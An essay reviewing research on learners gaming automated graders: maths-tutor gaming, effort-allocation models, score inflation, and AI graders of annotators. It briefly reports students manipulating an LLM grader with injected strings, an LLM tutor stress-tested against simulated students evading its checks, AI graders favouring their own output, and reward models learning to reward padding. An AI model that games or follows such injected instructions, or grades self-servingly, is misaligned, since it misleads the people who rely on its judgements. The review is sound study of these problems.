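A pupil can finish a step without having the skill by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepts a number, or by clicking through the hints and copying the answer. Neither trick should raise the program's estimate of the pupil's mastery, because it only gives credit for steps the pupil gets right on the first try, so the pupil gets more problems of the same kind. But Baker, Corbett and colleagues point out in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004) that the program eventually runs out of new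 problems and repeats old ones, and that teachers sometimes move pupils on so that they don't fall too far behind the class. A pupil who keeps using these tricks can therefore reach the next lesson without learning the skill.

Gaming might also distort the estimates themselves. Liu and colleagues added simulated gaming to the records of two maths tutors and trained three kinds of model on the altered data. Random guessing lowered a common measure of predictive accuracy by 15 per cent on average, hint abuse lowered it by about 2 per cent, and working through the options in order made almost no difference. However, the researchers simulated guessing by changing correct answers to incorrect ones, which would damage almost any model. They suggest that a tutor could mistake a heavy hint user for someone who has mastered the skill, but they did not measure mastery estimates.

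### What observers saw in five classrooms

The 2004 study followed 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, through a two-period Cognitive Tutor lesson on scatterplots. The pupils watched a presentation, took a pre-test, used the tutor and then took a post-test. In each test they drew a scatterplot from a set of data. During the lesson, two observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, in a fixed order, while appearing to look at someone else. They made 563 observations, about eight per pupil. To count as gaming, a pupil had to make several rapid, systematic errors or help requests within the 20 seconds.

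The lesson worked for most pupils, and the average score rose from 40 to 71 per cent. The observers saw 24 per cent of the pupils gaming the software at least once.

| Behaviour | Share of time | Correlation with post-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 3% | −0.38 |
| Talking about something else | 11% | −0.19 |
| Inactivity | 3% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary distractions | 1% | −0.08 |
| Talking about the maths | 4% | −0.24 |

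Only the correlations for gaming and for talking about the maths were statistically significant. The correlation for talking is odd, but pupils who gamed also talked more about the maths, perhaps because they were asking for answers or because teachers came over after seeing them gaming. Pupils who gamed often were no more likely than others to chat or drift off, so boredom with the subject is not a good explanation for gaming.

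Baker and colleagues concluded that gaming was much more strongly linked to poor learning than other off-task behaviour. But with 70 pupils, the gap between the two correlations (−0.38 for gaming and −0.19 for off-task behaviour) could easily be due to chance. *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior* reports that a later meta-analysis by the same research group found a significant negative relationship between off-task behaviour and learning.

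The eight pupils who gamed most scored 44 per cent on the post-test, against 78 per cent for the 53 who were never seen gaming. But they had also started far behind, with 8 per cent on the pre-test against 49. For a fairer comparison, the researchers picked out 24 pupils who had done equally badly on the pre-test but were never seen gaming, and these scored 68 per cent on the post-test. The 24-point gap is large, but with only eight pupils in the high-gaming group it was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = .10). The label "high-gaming" is also unreliable, because the researchers observed each pupil only about eight times, and a single sighting of gaming, or 12 per cent of observations, was enough to put a pupil in that group.

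Estimates of how common gaming is depend heavily on how long researchers observe pupils. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (2008) gives a range of 10 to 40 per cent of students across several systems. In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* (2024), Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues used a program to search the records of 402 ASSISTments pupils and found at least one instance of gaming for 94 per cent of them. But the program checked more than 200 clips per pupil, each 20 seconds long, and found gaming in fewer than 5 per cent of them.

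### Gaming that does no apparent harm

Some pupils who game the software still learn. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues trained a model on tutor records to find only the pupils whose gaming went with poor learning. It could tell one of these pupils from one who gamed without apparent harm 96 per cent of the time. It worked less well on the following year's pupils, who gamed 88 per cent more often, though fewer of the gamers learned poorly. A model trained on a scatterplot lesson was hardly better than chance at finding harmful gaming in a geometry lesson. The researchers had also seen pupils teaching each other new ways to game the software, which a model trained on the previous year's class may not recognise.

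Gaming might be harmless when a pupil clicks straight to the last hint, reads it as a worked example and then solves the next problem alone. *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations* (Huang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that some pupils do this. It also cites a study of steps that pupils knew little about, where repeated wrong attempts were associated with better learning than help requests were.

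When Huang and colleagues applied an established detector to an algebra tutor, the gaming it found had no overall association with learning. For a large proportion of pupils, more detected gaming was associated with more learning. They suspected that the detector's results reflected the design of the lessons as well as the pupils' intentions. In an earlier study of 22 algebra lessons, features of the lessons explained 56 per cent of the variation in gaming, and pupils gamed more where the material was abstract or unclear. Huang and colleagues therefore compared each pupil's behaviour with that of others on the same task. Gaming measured this way was more consistently associated with poor learning.

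This evidence is partly circular. If researchers choose a detector because the behaviour it finds correlates with poor learning, they can't use its results as independent evidence that gaming is harmful. The detector can still help a teacher decide which pupils need attention.

Gaming can also involve a fair amount of thought. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, recorded ten university students thinking aloud while they used chemistry tutoring software. While gaming, the students often said more and were more likely to process information and notice errors, but they planned less. They reacted to the software's feedback instead of working out an approach beforehand. Because the study had only ten students and a researcher prompted them to keep talking, it gives only a hint of what happens in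 maths classrooms.

### Gaming and falling behind

Pupils who game the software also tend to do worse later. Vanacore and colleagues cite studies in which gaming predicted lower state test scores and lower college enrolment, and Zhang and colleagues cite work linking it to a lower chance of choosing a science or technology degree.

None of this shows that gaming causes pupils to learn less. In the data that Vanacore and colleagues analysed, pupils with lower state test scores before the study gamed more during it. A 12-year-old who struggles with algebra may game because the exercises are too hard, and may do badly in later exams because of the same gaps in knowledge. Adjusting for a pre-test, as the 2004 study did, removes only part of this problem, since two pupils with equally low scores can differ in confidence, frustration or help at home. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2004 that gaming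 might be a symptom of a pupil's general approach to the tutor, in which case stopping it might have no effect on learning.

### What happened when researchers discouraged it

If gaming causes poor learning, an intervention that reduces gaming should also raise scores on a separate test. The table combines Vanacore and colleagues' own results with their review of earlier ones.

| Intervention | Effect on gaming | Effect on learning |
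|---|---|---|
| Ten-second delay before hints, with advice to use them sparingly | Fewer hint requests | No overall change; possible gain for weaker pupils |
| Graphs showing pupils their own behaviour (two studies) | Less gaming | Not measured |
| Animated dog that reacts to gaming, with extra exercises | Less gaming | Some improvement |
| Maths game in place of an ordinary tutor | Less gaming | Improvement |
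| Hints and feedback only after each problem set | Removed the usual means of gaming | Slightly worse for most pupils; possibly better for the heaviest gamers |

The dog looked pleased when pupils made an effort and annoyed when they gamed. Vanacore and colleagues report that the dog improved learning, but the original 2006 paper was more cautious. It described a benefit among pupils who received many of the extra exercises, and those pupils were not chosen at random. The exercises also covered exactly the material that pupils had skipped, so pupils may have learned the maths from them whether or not they stopped gaming.

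The maths game's benefit is similarly hard to interpret. A statistical analysis attributed all of it to pupils gaming the software less. But the game also had characters and a story, and pupils who enjoy an activity may both game less and learn more. Vanacore and colleagues compared two other algebra games with ordinary ASSISTments. One, DragonBox, probably helped pupils a little, regardless of how inclined they were to game the software. The other had almost no effect on the average pupil and probably did some harm to those inclined to game the software.

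The test of delayed help is the most informative, because it was a large randomised trial that took away the means of gaming. The analysis covered 1,976 American seventh-graders, who each used one of four programs for up to nine half-hour sessions. In ordinary ASSISTments, pupils had hints and feedback throughout. In the delayed version, they could enter only one answer per question and got no help until the end of the set. All the pupils then took a ten-question algebra test.

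Delayed help lowered test scores by an estimated 0.10 standard deviations for pupils with an average tendency to game. The loss was smaller for pupils more inclined to game, and only about the 5 per cent most inclined may have benefited.

In the same estimates, most of the gap remained when delayed help kept pupils from gaming in the usual ways. Each additional unit on the model's scale of gaming tendency went with a test score 0.51 standard deviations lower with immediate help and 0.41 lower with delayed help. This suggests that most of the relationship comes from other differences between the pupils. The evidence is not conclusive, because the delayed version also took away help that struggling pupils may have needed, and pupils could still answer carelessly. The researchers also had to estimate, from earlier test scores and other background data, which pupils in the delayed group would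 have gamed if they had been able to. They put the probability that delay was relatively better for gamers at about 90 per cent, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.41 is itself uncertain.

Blocking one way to game the software may also just lead pupils to another. Baker writes in *Closing the Loop* that delays between hints appear to have prompted new gaming strategies. Even when a teacher tells pupils to stop, they typically resume gaming as soon as the teacher walks away, according to Baker's retrospective.

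In the 2004 paper, Baker and colleagues also suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could see and use in grading. They noted that this would reward pupils for trying to learn, "or at least persuading the software" that they were trying. A pupil could presumably satisfy a simple version by waiting ten seconds before each guess. In their later work on detection, they warned that a detector will quickly stop working if pupils have a reason to game it.

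### Tutors built on language models

Pupils can type anything to a language-model tutor, so they can try to get it to give them an answer or a good mark. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that researchers rarely measure this. It cites one study in which students who didn't meet the marking criteria got high scores by "manipulating the LLM to output specific strings". This shows that students exploited the grader, but not how much they went on to learn.

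Developers have begun to test for such tricks before pupils use the software. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a programming tutor that must withstand simulated students who demand solutions or try to get round its checks. The tutor must never reveal a full solution, and must stay within its permitted level of help in at least 95 per cent of turns when students pressure it. Nobody should be able to pass its mastery exam by slipping instructions to the grader or because the grader fails. The developers also limit how often the tutor may withhold help from students who genuinely want it, which they treat as the more harmful error. The ASSISTments trial supports that priority, since withholding help did the average pupil more harm than good. But because the students in these tests are simulated, passing the tests does not show that a real student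 would learn more.

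## Why some graders teach the skill and others do not

The table compares the main cases. Its last column gives the strongest evidence in each, which ranges from a demonstration of a weakness to a measured effect on the skill.

| Learners and grader | Stakes | What earned marks | What an independent measure showed | What got worse | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students, brain-tumour simulator | None | Force, bleeding and two measures of movement | Blinded experts rated coached students higher on several scales | Speed of the dominant hand | Measured effect after one session |
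| Airline pilots, human examiners with a fixed altitude limit | Licence | Little height lost in a stall recovery | No measure | Teaching of the recovery | Regulator's survey of training |
| Brazilian pupils, essay software | Low in practice, high in the exam | Features that predict exam marks | Human examiners' marks rose slightly | Nothing the researchers measured | Measured effect in a large randomised trial |
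| Graduate-school applicants, e-rater | University admission | Grammar, vocabulary and structure | No measure | Unknown | Demonstration |
| School pupils, Edgenuity | Course marks | Keywords | No measure | Unknown | Learners' attempts |
| PTE candidates, Pearson's software | Visas and university places | Fluency, pronunciation, language and content | No comparison of coached and uncoached candidates | Unknown | Learners' attempts |
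| Programming students, automatic markers | Course marks | Test cases passed | No measure of testing skill | Unknown | Learners' attempts |
| Maths pupils, tutoring software | Progress through lessons | Correct steps | Frequent gamers scored lower | Possibly the gamers' learning | Correlations, and trials of remedies |

Where researchers used an independent measure, most learners had gained something. The best-documented tricks come from cases without such a measure. We can't tell from the table whether high stakes produce gaming and low stakes produce skill, because the stakes and the type of evidence vary together. Researchers can run trials when little depends on the score, while testing companies and journalists look for tricks when a lot does. A model of how people divide their effort helps to separate the possible causes.

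### Effort goes where the marks are

Economists worked on this problem long before AI graders existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

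In the model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. An hour of work takes the same effort whichever task it goes to. If pay rises only with the measured tasks, the worker has no financial reason to spend time on the others. When an unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can therefore be a fixed wage. This result depends on the assumption that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.

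The conclusion changes if the tasks support each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, a bonus for basic skills encourages both, and the critics' objection is much weaker.

A learner practising for a grader is in a similar position, with marks in place of pay. Take a student who has ten hours to prepare for an essay test. The grader gives a weight of w₁ to surface features, such as vocabulary and linking phrases, and w₂ to argument. An hour of study adds 1 point to surface features and 1 to argument. An hour of memorising stock phrases adds 3 to surface features and nothing to argument. The value of an hour is:

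study = w₁ + w₂

memorising = 3w₁

Studying raises the grade more only if the grader gives argument more than twice the weight of surface features (w₂ > 2 × w₁).

| Weight on surface features | Weight on argument | Marks from ten hours of study | Marks from ten hours of memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 6 |

Equal weights make memorising the better choice, even though they sound fair. If the grader does not measure argument at all, an hour of study earns w₁ and an hour of memorising earns 3w₁, whatever w₁ is. Changing the weights will not help in that case, so the designer needs a new measurement.

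### When any scoring rule can reward study

The computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can reward the effort an evaluator wants. In their model, a learner divides a fixed amount of effort among activities. The evaluator cannot observe the effort, only features of the result:

featureᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

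Here x₁ is the effort spent on activity 1, and α₁ᵢ is how much each unit of that effort contributes to feature i. The function fᵢ always rises, but it may rise more slowly as effort increases.

In general, an evaluator can get the learner to choose a given set of activities only if no mix of effort on them can be replaced with less total effort, on any activities, that keeps every feature at least as high. If such a replacement exists, the learner can use the effort saved to raise the score further. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that, conversely, if no such replacement exists, some scoring rule will make the chosen activities the learner's best option.

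Their classroom example shows how studying can be the best use of a student's time even when it is never the quickest way to raise any single mark. An hour of study adds 2 points to the student's test mark and 2 to the homework mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. Matching the gains from an hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is longer than studying. Studying is therefore the best use of the hour if the teacher weights the test and homework equally, but cheating is better if the grade depends on the test alone.

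The essay example also satisfies the condition, because memorising phrases never produces an argument. But suppose candidates can also memorise stock arguments that the grader scores as reasoning, at 2 points an hour. They can then match an hour of study in 50 minutes, with 20 spent on phrases and 30 on stock arguments, so the condition fails and no weights can make study the best choice.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's other main result is that if any formula for combining the features can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. This covers every formula in which a higher feature never lowers the score and some improvement always raises it. So if no weighted sum works, the evaluator needs to find better features or make the shortcut harder.

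The theorem does not cover rules that lower a mark when a feature is suspiciously high, such as a penalty for absurdly rare vocabulary. It also assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity adds to each feature, which no testing company knows exactly. And it applies to one kind of learner at a time, so weights that encourage a strong student to study may not work for a weak one.

### How well the model fits the cases

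The model fits best where the grader gave no credit for part of the skill. The surgical students were not graded on how fast they removed tumours, and only the uncoached group got faster. In Brazil, the practice software predicted marks on the same criteria that human examiners later applied, and those marks rose. Grading more of the skill does not always help, though. The Navy scoring rule that included a pilot's control movements worked about as well as a simpler rule with better thresholds.

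Whether students learn the skill also depends on how much effort the shortcut saves. A list of keywords takes seconds to write, but a policy proposal that names an action and someone to carry it out takes some thought, even for a student who only wants to satisfy the software. The shortcut there saves little effort compared with doing the real work.

Weaker learners gain less from studying, so shortcuts are relatively more attractive to them. If an hour of study adds only half a point to surface features and half a point to argument, argument must carry more than five times the weight of surface features before studying raises the grade more than the shortcut does. In the maths classrooms that Baker and colleagues observed, none of the eight students who gamed most often had scored above 17 per cent on the pre-test. Baker and colleagues also suggest other reasons these students might game,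 such as learned helplessness or a focus on performing well instead of learning.

The role of the stakes is less clear. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, learners always spend all their effort on raising the score, so doubling every weight doesn't change how they spend it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's, a worker with no bonus will follow the employer's wishes, but even a small bonus can pull attention towards the measured task. Some PTE candidates pay tutors for private templates, which fits the idea that high stakes make people search harder for shortcuts. But maths pupils game tutoring software just to finish an exercise, which may be enough of a reward for a bored or struggling 12-year-old.

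A shortcut is also worth less if it may not fit the next task. Suppose a memorised passage suits the essay question with probability p and otherwise scores nothing. With equal weights of 0.5, an hour of memorising is worth 1.5p on average, while an hour of study is worth 1. Memorising is the better choice only if the passage fits more than two times in three. This may be why general-purpose templates are so popular in PTE, and why a program that stores the expected answers fails on hidden test cases. Predictable tasks can also weaken learning even when nobody is tempted to cheat, as seems to have happened with the pilots who practised failures they knew were coming.

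Fast feedback lets learners correct their mistakes sooner, but it also lets them find out sooner what the grader rewards, so its overall effect is unclear. The maths pupils who got help only after each problem set learned slightly less on average, even though the delay removed the usual means of gaming. The basic model leaves out the effect of feedback speed because it assumes learners know the scoring rule from the start.

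Shortcuts are more worth finding when people can share them. A trick that takes 20 hours to discover and saves each user five hours is not worth looking for alone, but it saves the group time once more than four people use it. PTE candidates pass on templates in forums, and maths pupils have taught each other new ways to game their tutor.

Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that keeping a rule secret is a weak defence, because people can learn about the rule from the decisions they observe, and secrecy gives insiders an advantage. They also oppose using a score that no behaviour can change, since that would remove the incentive to learn along with the incentive to cheat.

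### What the model leaves out

Learners in the model choose how to spend their time, and they neglect an unscored part of the skill only because something else is rewarded more. The surgical students do not fit this description well, because they did not know the weights and no one has suggested that they chose to sacrifice speed.

Fazlollahi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in those students. Some changes were the targets themselves, others, such as the widest gap between the instruments, were closely tied to a target, and others, including damage to healthy tissue, had a more complicated relationship with what the software taught. The researchers suggest that the dominant hand slowed because training in one hand carried over to the other. All four targets required good control of the non-dominant hand, and concentrating on it may have changed how the students moved the dominant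 one. If so, the slowing was a side effect of how people learn movements, and nobody could have predicted it from the scoring weights.

False beliefs about the grader cause a different problem, because learners respond to the rule they imagine. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had completed a game-based assessment. The company had not told them who or what would judge them, but most suspected an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected it, the more they reported adjusting their behaviour. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion explains very little of the variation in how much adjustment applicants reported.

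The researchers' experiments give stronger evidence. In one, on two occasions at least four days apart, people described how they approached tasks. Those who moved from a human assessor to an AI described themselves as more analytical the second time, and those who moved from an AI to a human described themselves as less analytical. They were evidently adapting to whoever they thought was judging them. Because these are self-descriptions, they do not show whether anyone worked differently.

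The model also assumes that learners can work out the best response. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge this and suggest that later work consider people with behavioural biases. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who do not fully understand the scoring rule or how their actions affect the features it uses.

It can be hard to learn a grader's rules from scores. Suppose a speaking habit adds 3 points, but a candidate's score typically varies by 5 points from one sitting to the next for other reasons. A candidate who takes the test once with the habit and once without it will score higher with the habit only about two times in three. A useless habit will appear to help about half the time. Some learners will therefore miss a real weakness in the grader, while others will spend months practicing habits that don't raise their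 scores.

### Score inflation without AI

These incentives can exist without an AI grader. Scores on ordinary school tests can rise faster than the skill being tested, a problem known as *score inflation*. Researchers have looked for it by comparing results on state tests, which have consequences for schools, with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test given to a sample of American pupils. Schools have nothing to gain from NAEP results.

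Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz, who studied the state's results, told Education Week that the two sets of scores should have moved more or less together and called the state gains "bogus".

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) examined the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, whose rapidly rising scores were known as the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and head teachers were evaluated and, in some cases, how much they were paid.

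Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils in Texas and by 0.15 for pupils of colour. On the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. The NAEP gains were similar to those in the rest of the country. Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Texas pupils improved on NAEP by substantially more than pupils nationally, but their gain on the state test was still much larger.

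The two tests also gave different results on racial inequality. On NAEP, the gap between black and white fourth-graders in reading was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly larger than in 1994. On the state test, it was about half as large and shrinking. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on narrow test preparation. Part of the difference could also have come from the state test being easy, if many white pupils already scored near the top and had little room to improve.

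The state published the questions after each round of testing. The next year's test was new, but it used similar question types, wording and graphics. Some schools hired outside contractors to help teachers and pupils prepare. In the effort model, predictable questions meant that narrow practice took less effort. Klein and colleagues call this explanation plausible but did not test it.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state tests. Schools that did well on one of these three tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between school averages of 0.71 to 0.88. The correlations between school averages on these tests and on the state tests ranged only from −0.07 to 0.21, so a school's average on the state test was almost no guide to how it would do on the others. For individual pupils the correlations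 were much more ordinary, between 0.42 and 0.53. The 20 schools did not represent the state, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

NAEP is an imperfect check because it may cover different material and pupils have little reason to try hard. Low effort alone could explain the different trends only if effort also changed over time. Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein worked, had found that Texas pupils scored higher on NAEP than similar pupils in other states. The two reports can both be right, since a state can teach relatively well and still have a test that exaggerates its progress, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes them as in direct conflict.

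*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, raises a more fundamental objection. It attributes inflated scores to deliberate cheating by educators and calls the evidence against test preparation "less than abundant". One of the studies it criticizes is the 1991 study by Koretz and others, which did not name the school district or the tests.

The findings from Texas and Kentucky do not depend on that district. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* also reports considerable score inflation in several states with very different testing systems. But a gap between scores on two tests cannot show whether teachers coached pupils, narrowed their lessons or changed the answers. Changed answers can raise scores without pupils learning either the skill or the test. Texas teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases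 of cheating there.

### Do AI graders differ in kind?

AI graders may be different partly because they make marking so cheap. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), ChatGPT marked 4,160 short picture captions for $11.67, plus a day of a researcher's time to write and run the program. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each to mark the same captions, at a total cost of $6,480. At the ChatGPT price, a learner could have 1,000 captions marked for less than $3. A human examiner could not offer that much practice for so little money. A learner can use the practice to improve at the skill or to search for weaknesses in the grader.

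Any weakness in a grader is more useful to test takers when the grader is consistent. A trick that fools one human examiner in three may fail on any given attempt, while one that fools an unchanging program works for everyone who uses it. Human examiners may also become suspicious after reading the same passage 50 times, but software will not detect the repetition unless someone has programmed it to compare answers.

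Multiple-choice tests are also cheap to mark and perfectly consistent, yet scores on one in Texas became inflated. Pilots learned a poor way to recover from stalls when human examiners applied a simple numerical limit. Both problems arose because the target was predictable and covered only part of the skill.

AI could even reduce the problem, because a language model can mark written arguments at a scale where schools previously relied on multiple choice. In the essay example, this would provide the missing measure of argument if the model judges the reasoning and not just the style in which people usually write it.

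Human and AI grading also overlap. According to TOEFL Resources' *the pte now has human raters*, people were already marking PTE answers that the software flagged as anomalous before human raters had a regular part in the scoring.

Almog and colleagues tested directly whether people work differently for an AI. In November 2024 they asked 208 online workers to write interesting, effortful and accurate captions for 20 pictures. They told some workers, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and told the rest that a graduate student would. A caption in the top 30 per cent for its picture earned a dollar. Both ChatGPT and graduate students then marked every caption out of 9.

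| Average per caption | Workers expecting ChatGPT | Workers expecting a human |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Writing time in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Share with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Mark from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Mark from human graders | 5.07 | 4.97 |

ChatGPT gave lower marks to workers who expected it to grade their captions, while human graders gave those workers slightly higher marks. When captions of equal length were compared, both kinds of grader gave these workers lower marks, by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations. Almog and colleagues conclude that an AI evaluator leads people to produce more work, but of lower quality.

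There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. Longer captions can contain more detail, which is part of doing the task well, so a comparison at equal length removes one way the ChatGPT group may have done better. The pasting figures also depend heavily on a few people. Twenty-six of the 208 workers pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and about ten extra workers pasting in every round would account for the whole difference between the groups.

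The human graders also rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. An extra 100 characters raised their marks by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by 0.5. Almog and colleagues suggest that workers expecting a human grader may have kept their captions short because they thought people preferred concise writing. If so, the workers held a false belief about human graders, much like the beliefs PTE candidates hold about software.

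The experiment took about 75 minutes, so it is better evidence of how people react to being told about an AI than of what they learn by practising for one. The Brazilian trial, in which adding human graders made no detectable difference, is more relevant to learning. But its pupils wrote at most five practice essays on the platform, far fewer than they could have written with unlimited attempts.

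## When AI grades the people who train and check AI

Some people's work shapes AI systems. Data annotators label the examples a model learns from, raters choose the better of two answers, and reviewers look for faults in a model's output. If software grades these people and they learn what the grader rewards instead of the skill, this can harm every model that depends on their judgement. They are also supposed to notice when an AI is wrong, which is hard if they earn more by agreeing with it.

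### Grading people and assisting them

An AI assistant gives a person input for a judgement, such as a suggested label. An AI grader scores the judgement, and the score can affect the person's pay, their future work or whether anyone uses what they produced.

*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of grading. Students at Manchester Metropolitan University matched phrases in British car adverts to the manufacturer's list of features for each car, choosing from about 16 candidates per phrase. The researchers then gave the same task to one of Google's Gemini models. On 1,301 phrases, the model agreed with the students at a kappa of 0.68. Pairs of students agreed at a kappa of 0.64 on the 108 phrases that more than one student had labelled. Because the two figures come from different samples, the researchers claimed only that the model was as reliable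 as one more human annotator.

They then used the model to score the students. They had preregistered a rule to flag an annotator only if that person agreed poorly with both the model and other students. Too few students had labelled the same phrases for the rule to flag anyone. The researchers still removed two of the 44 annotator accounts based on the model's score alone. One had a kappa of 0.03 over six records and the other 0.23 over 24. A manual review confirmed that both annotators had misread the task. One of their mistakes was to link the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel.

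The researchers replaced those 30 records with the model's labels. Agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while agreement between people stayed the same. The change is tiny, and the discarded work was bad. But the figure would also have risen if the two annotators had been right and the model wrong, because the researchers removed the labels of people who disagreed with the model and used the model's labels instead. The students had already finished before the scoring, so none of them learned the grader.

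AI can also judge individual labels without scoring the people who made them. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), researchers combined human and AI annotations of clinical-trial documents and had a separate language model adjudicate them. Human experts decided the cases where that model had low confidence and checked a random sample of the rest.

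Other projects use AI only as an assistant. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, reviewers see a language model's suggested label before they choose their own. For a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two annotators labeled 112 items with help from a language model and agreed on 106. Agreement may have been high because the categories were clear or because the model steered both people to the same answers.

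A small change in procedure can turn an AI assistant into a grader. A language model that comments on a programmer's code is an assistant as long as a colleague decides whether to accept the code. It becomes a grader if its score can block the code or counts toward the programmer's performance review.

### How agreement can rise while checking gets worse

Suppose a company pays annotators partly for agreeing with an AI grader. The risk develops in five steps:

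1. The grader scores the annotators' labels.
2. The company pays or keeps annotators according to their scores.
3. The annotators' judgements drift towards what the grader rewards.
4. Developers use those judgements to train or test the next model.
5. Agreement between people and AI rises, and developers take this as proof that the AI is reliable, although people no longer check it independently.

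A hypothetical example shows why the company might not notice. Annotators label 1,000 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The grader is right about 900 of them. The annotators are also right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the grader's. They therefore agree with the grader on 82 per cent of the answers (both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent) and catch 90 of its 100 mistakes.

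The annotators then begin to give the label they expect the grader to want on some of the answers, and always guess it correctly.

| Share of answers on which annotators follow the grader | Agreement with the grader | Annotators' accuracy | Grader's mistakes caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 90% | 90 |
| Half | 91% | 90% | 45 |
| Four-fifths | 96% | 90% | 18 |

The annotators' overall accuracy stays the same because the grader is right as often as they are, so an expert who checked a random sample of their labels would find the usual number of mistakes. The annotators have become much worse only on the answers the grader gets wrong.

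The grader may well be more accurate than the annotators, in which case following it would improve the labels. When Ventirozos and colleagues audited disagreements over phrases that students had linked to several features, most came from the students' mistakes or from over-generous linking. For training data, better labels may be worth some loss of independence. But people employed to find the AI's mistakes are of little use if they follow it, however accurate it is.

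A company could get the same result by choosing whom to keep, even if nobody learned anything. An expert who is right 98 per cent of the time would agree with the grader in this example on about 88 per cent of answers, compared with 66 per cent for a careless annotator who is right 70 per cent of the time and 100 per cent for someone who always followed the grader. A low cut-off would remove the careless annotator, which is roughly how the car-advert researchers used their scores. A bonus for the highest agreement would reward the follower ahead of the expert.

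The drift can then reach the next model through its training. Developers commonly ask raters to compare pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* that predicts the raters' choices, and train a language model to score well on it. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the usual formula sets:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, the longer answer gets an extra 0.41 of reward. If those raters are graded by an AI that gives higher scores to long answers, and they start picking the longer one 75 per cent of the time, the extra reward rises to 1.10. Training then rewards the next model more for padding its answers. If developers use that model as the next grader, the preference for long answers could grow again.

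### Which steps have evidence

The best evidence that people's judgements shift towards an AI's comes from an experiment on AI assistance. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered study in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Seeing a language model's suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's.

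The researchers then used these labels to evaluate the models with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. In some categories, the same models scored as much as 0.56 higher against the influenced labels than against labels from unassisted people, so developers who trusted the higher scores would have thought the models much better.

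This is strong evidence that testing AI against human labels can make the AI look better than it is. It is weaker evidence about grading, because these annotators saw the model's answer to each item, while graded annotators might see only a score afterwards and have to work out what earns a high one. But pay tied to that score would give graded annotators a reason to follow the grader that these annotators did not have. The tasks were also subjective, so a label that moved towards the model's was not necessarily worse.

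What annotators drift towards depends on what the grader scores highly, and AI models seem to favour their own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. Hong's employer, the research group Epoch AI, had tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none did any task to the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists graphic design and planning research projects among the tasks in this series.

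An annotator whose grader had this preference could lose marks for writing a better answer than the model's. The easiest way to score well might then be to submit or imitate the model's writing. Epoch's finding shows a weakness in models that could be used as graders, but no annotators took part. The closest evidence about people comes from the caption-writing experiment described earlier, in which workers pasted in more text when they expected ChatGPT to judge them.

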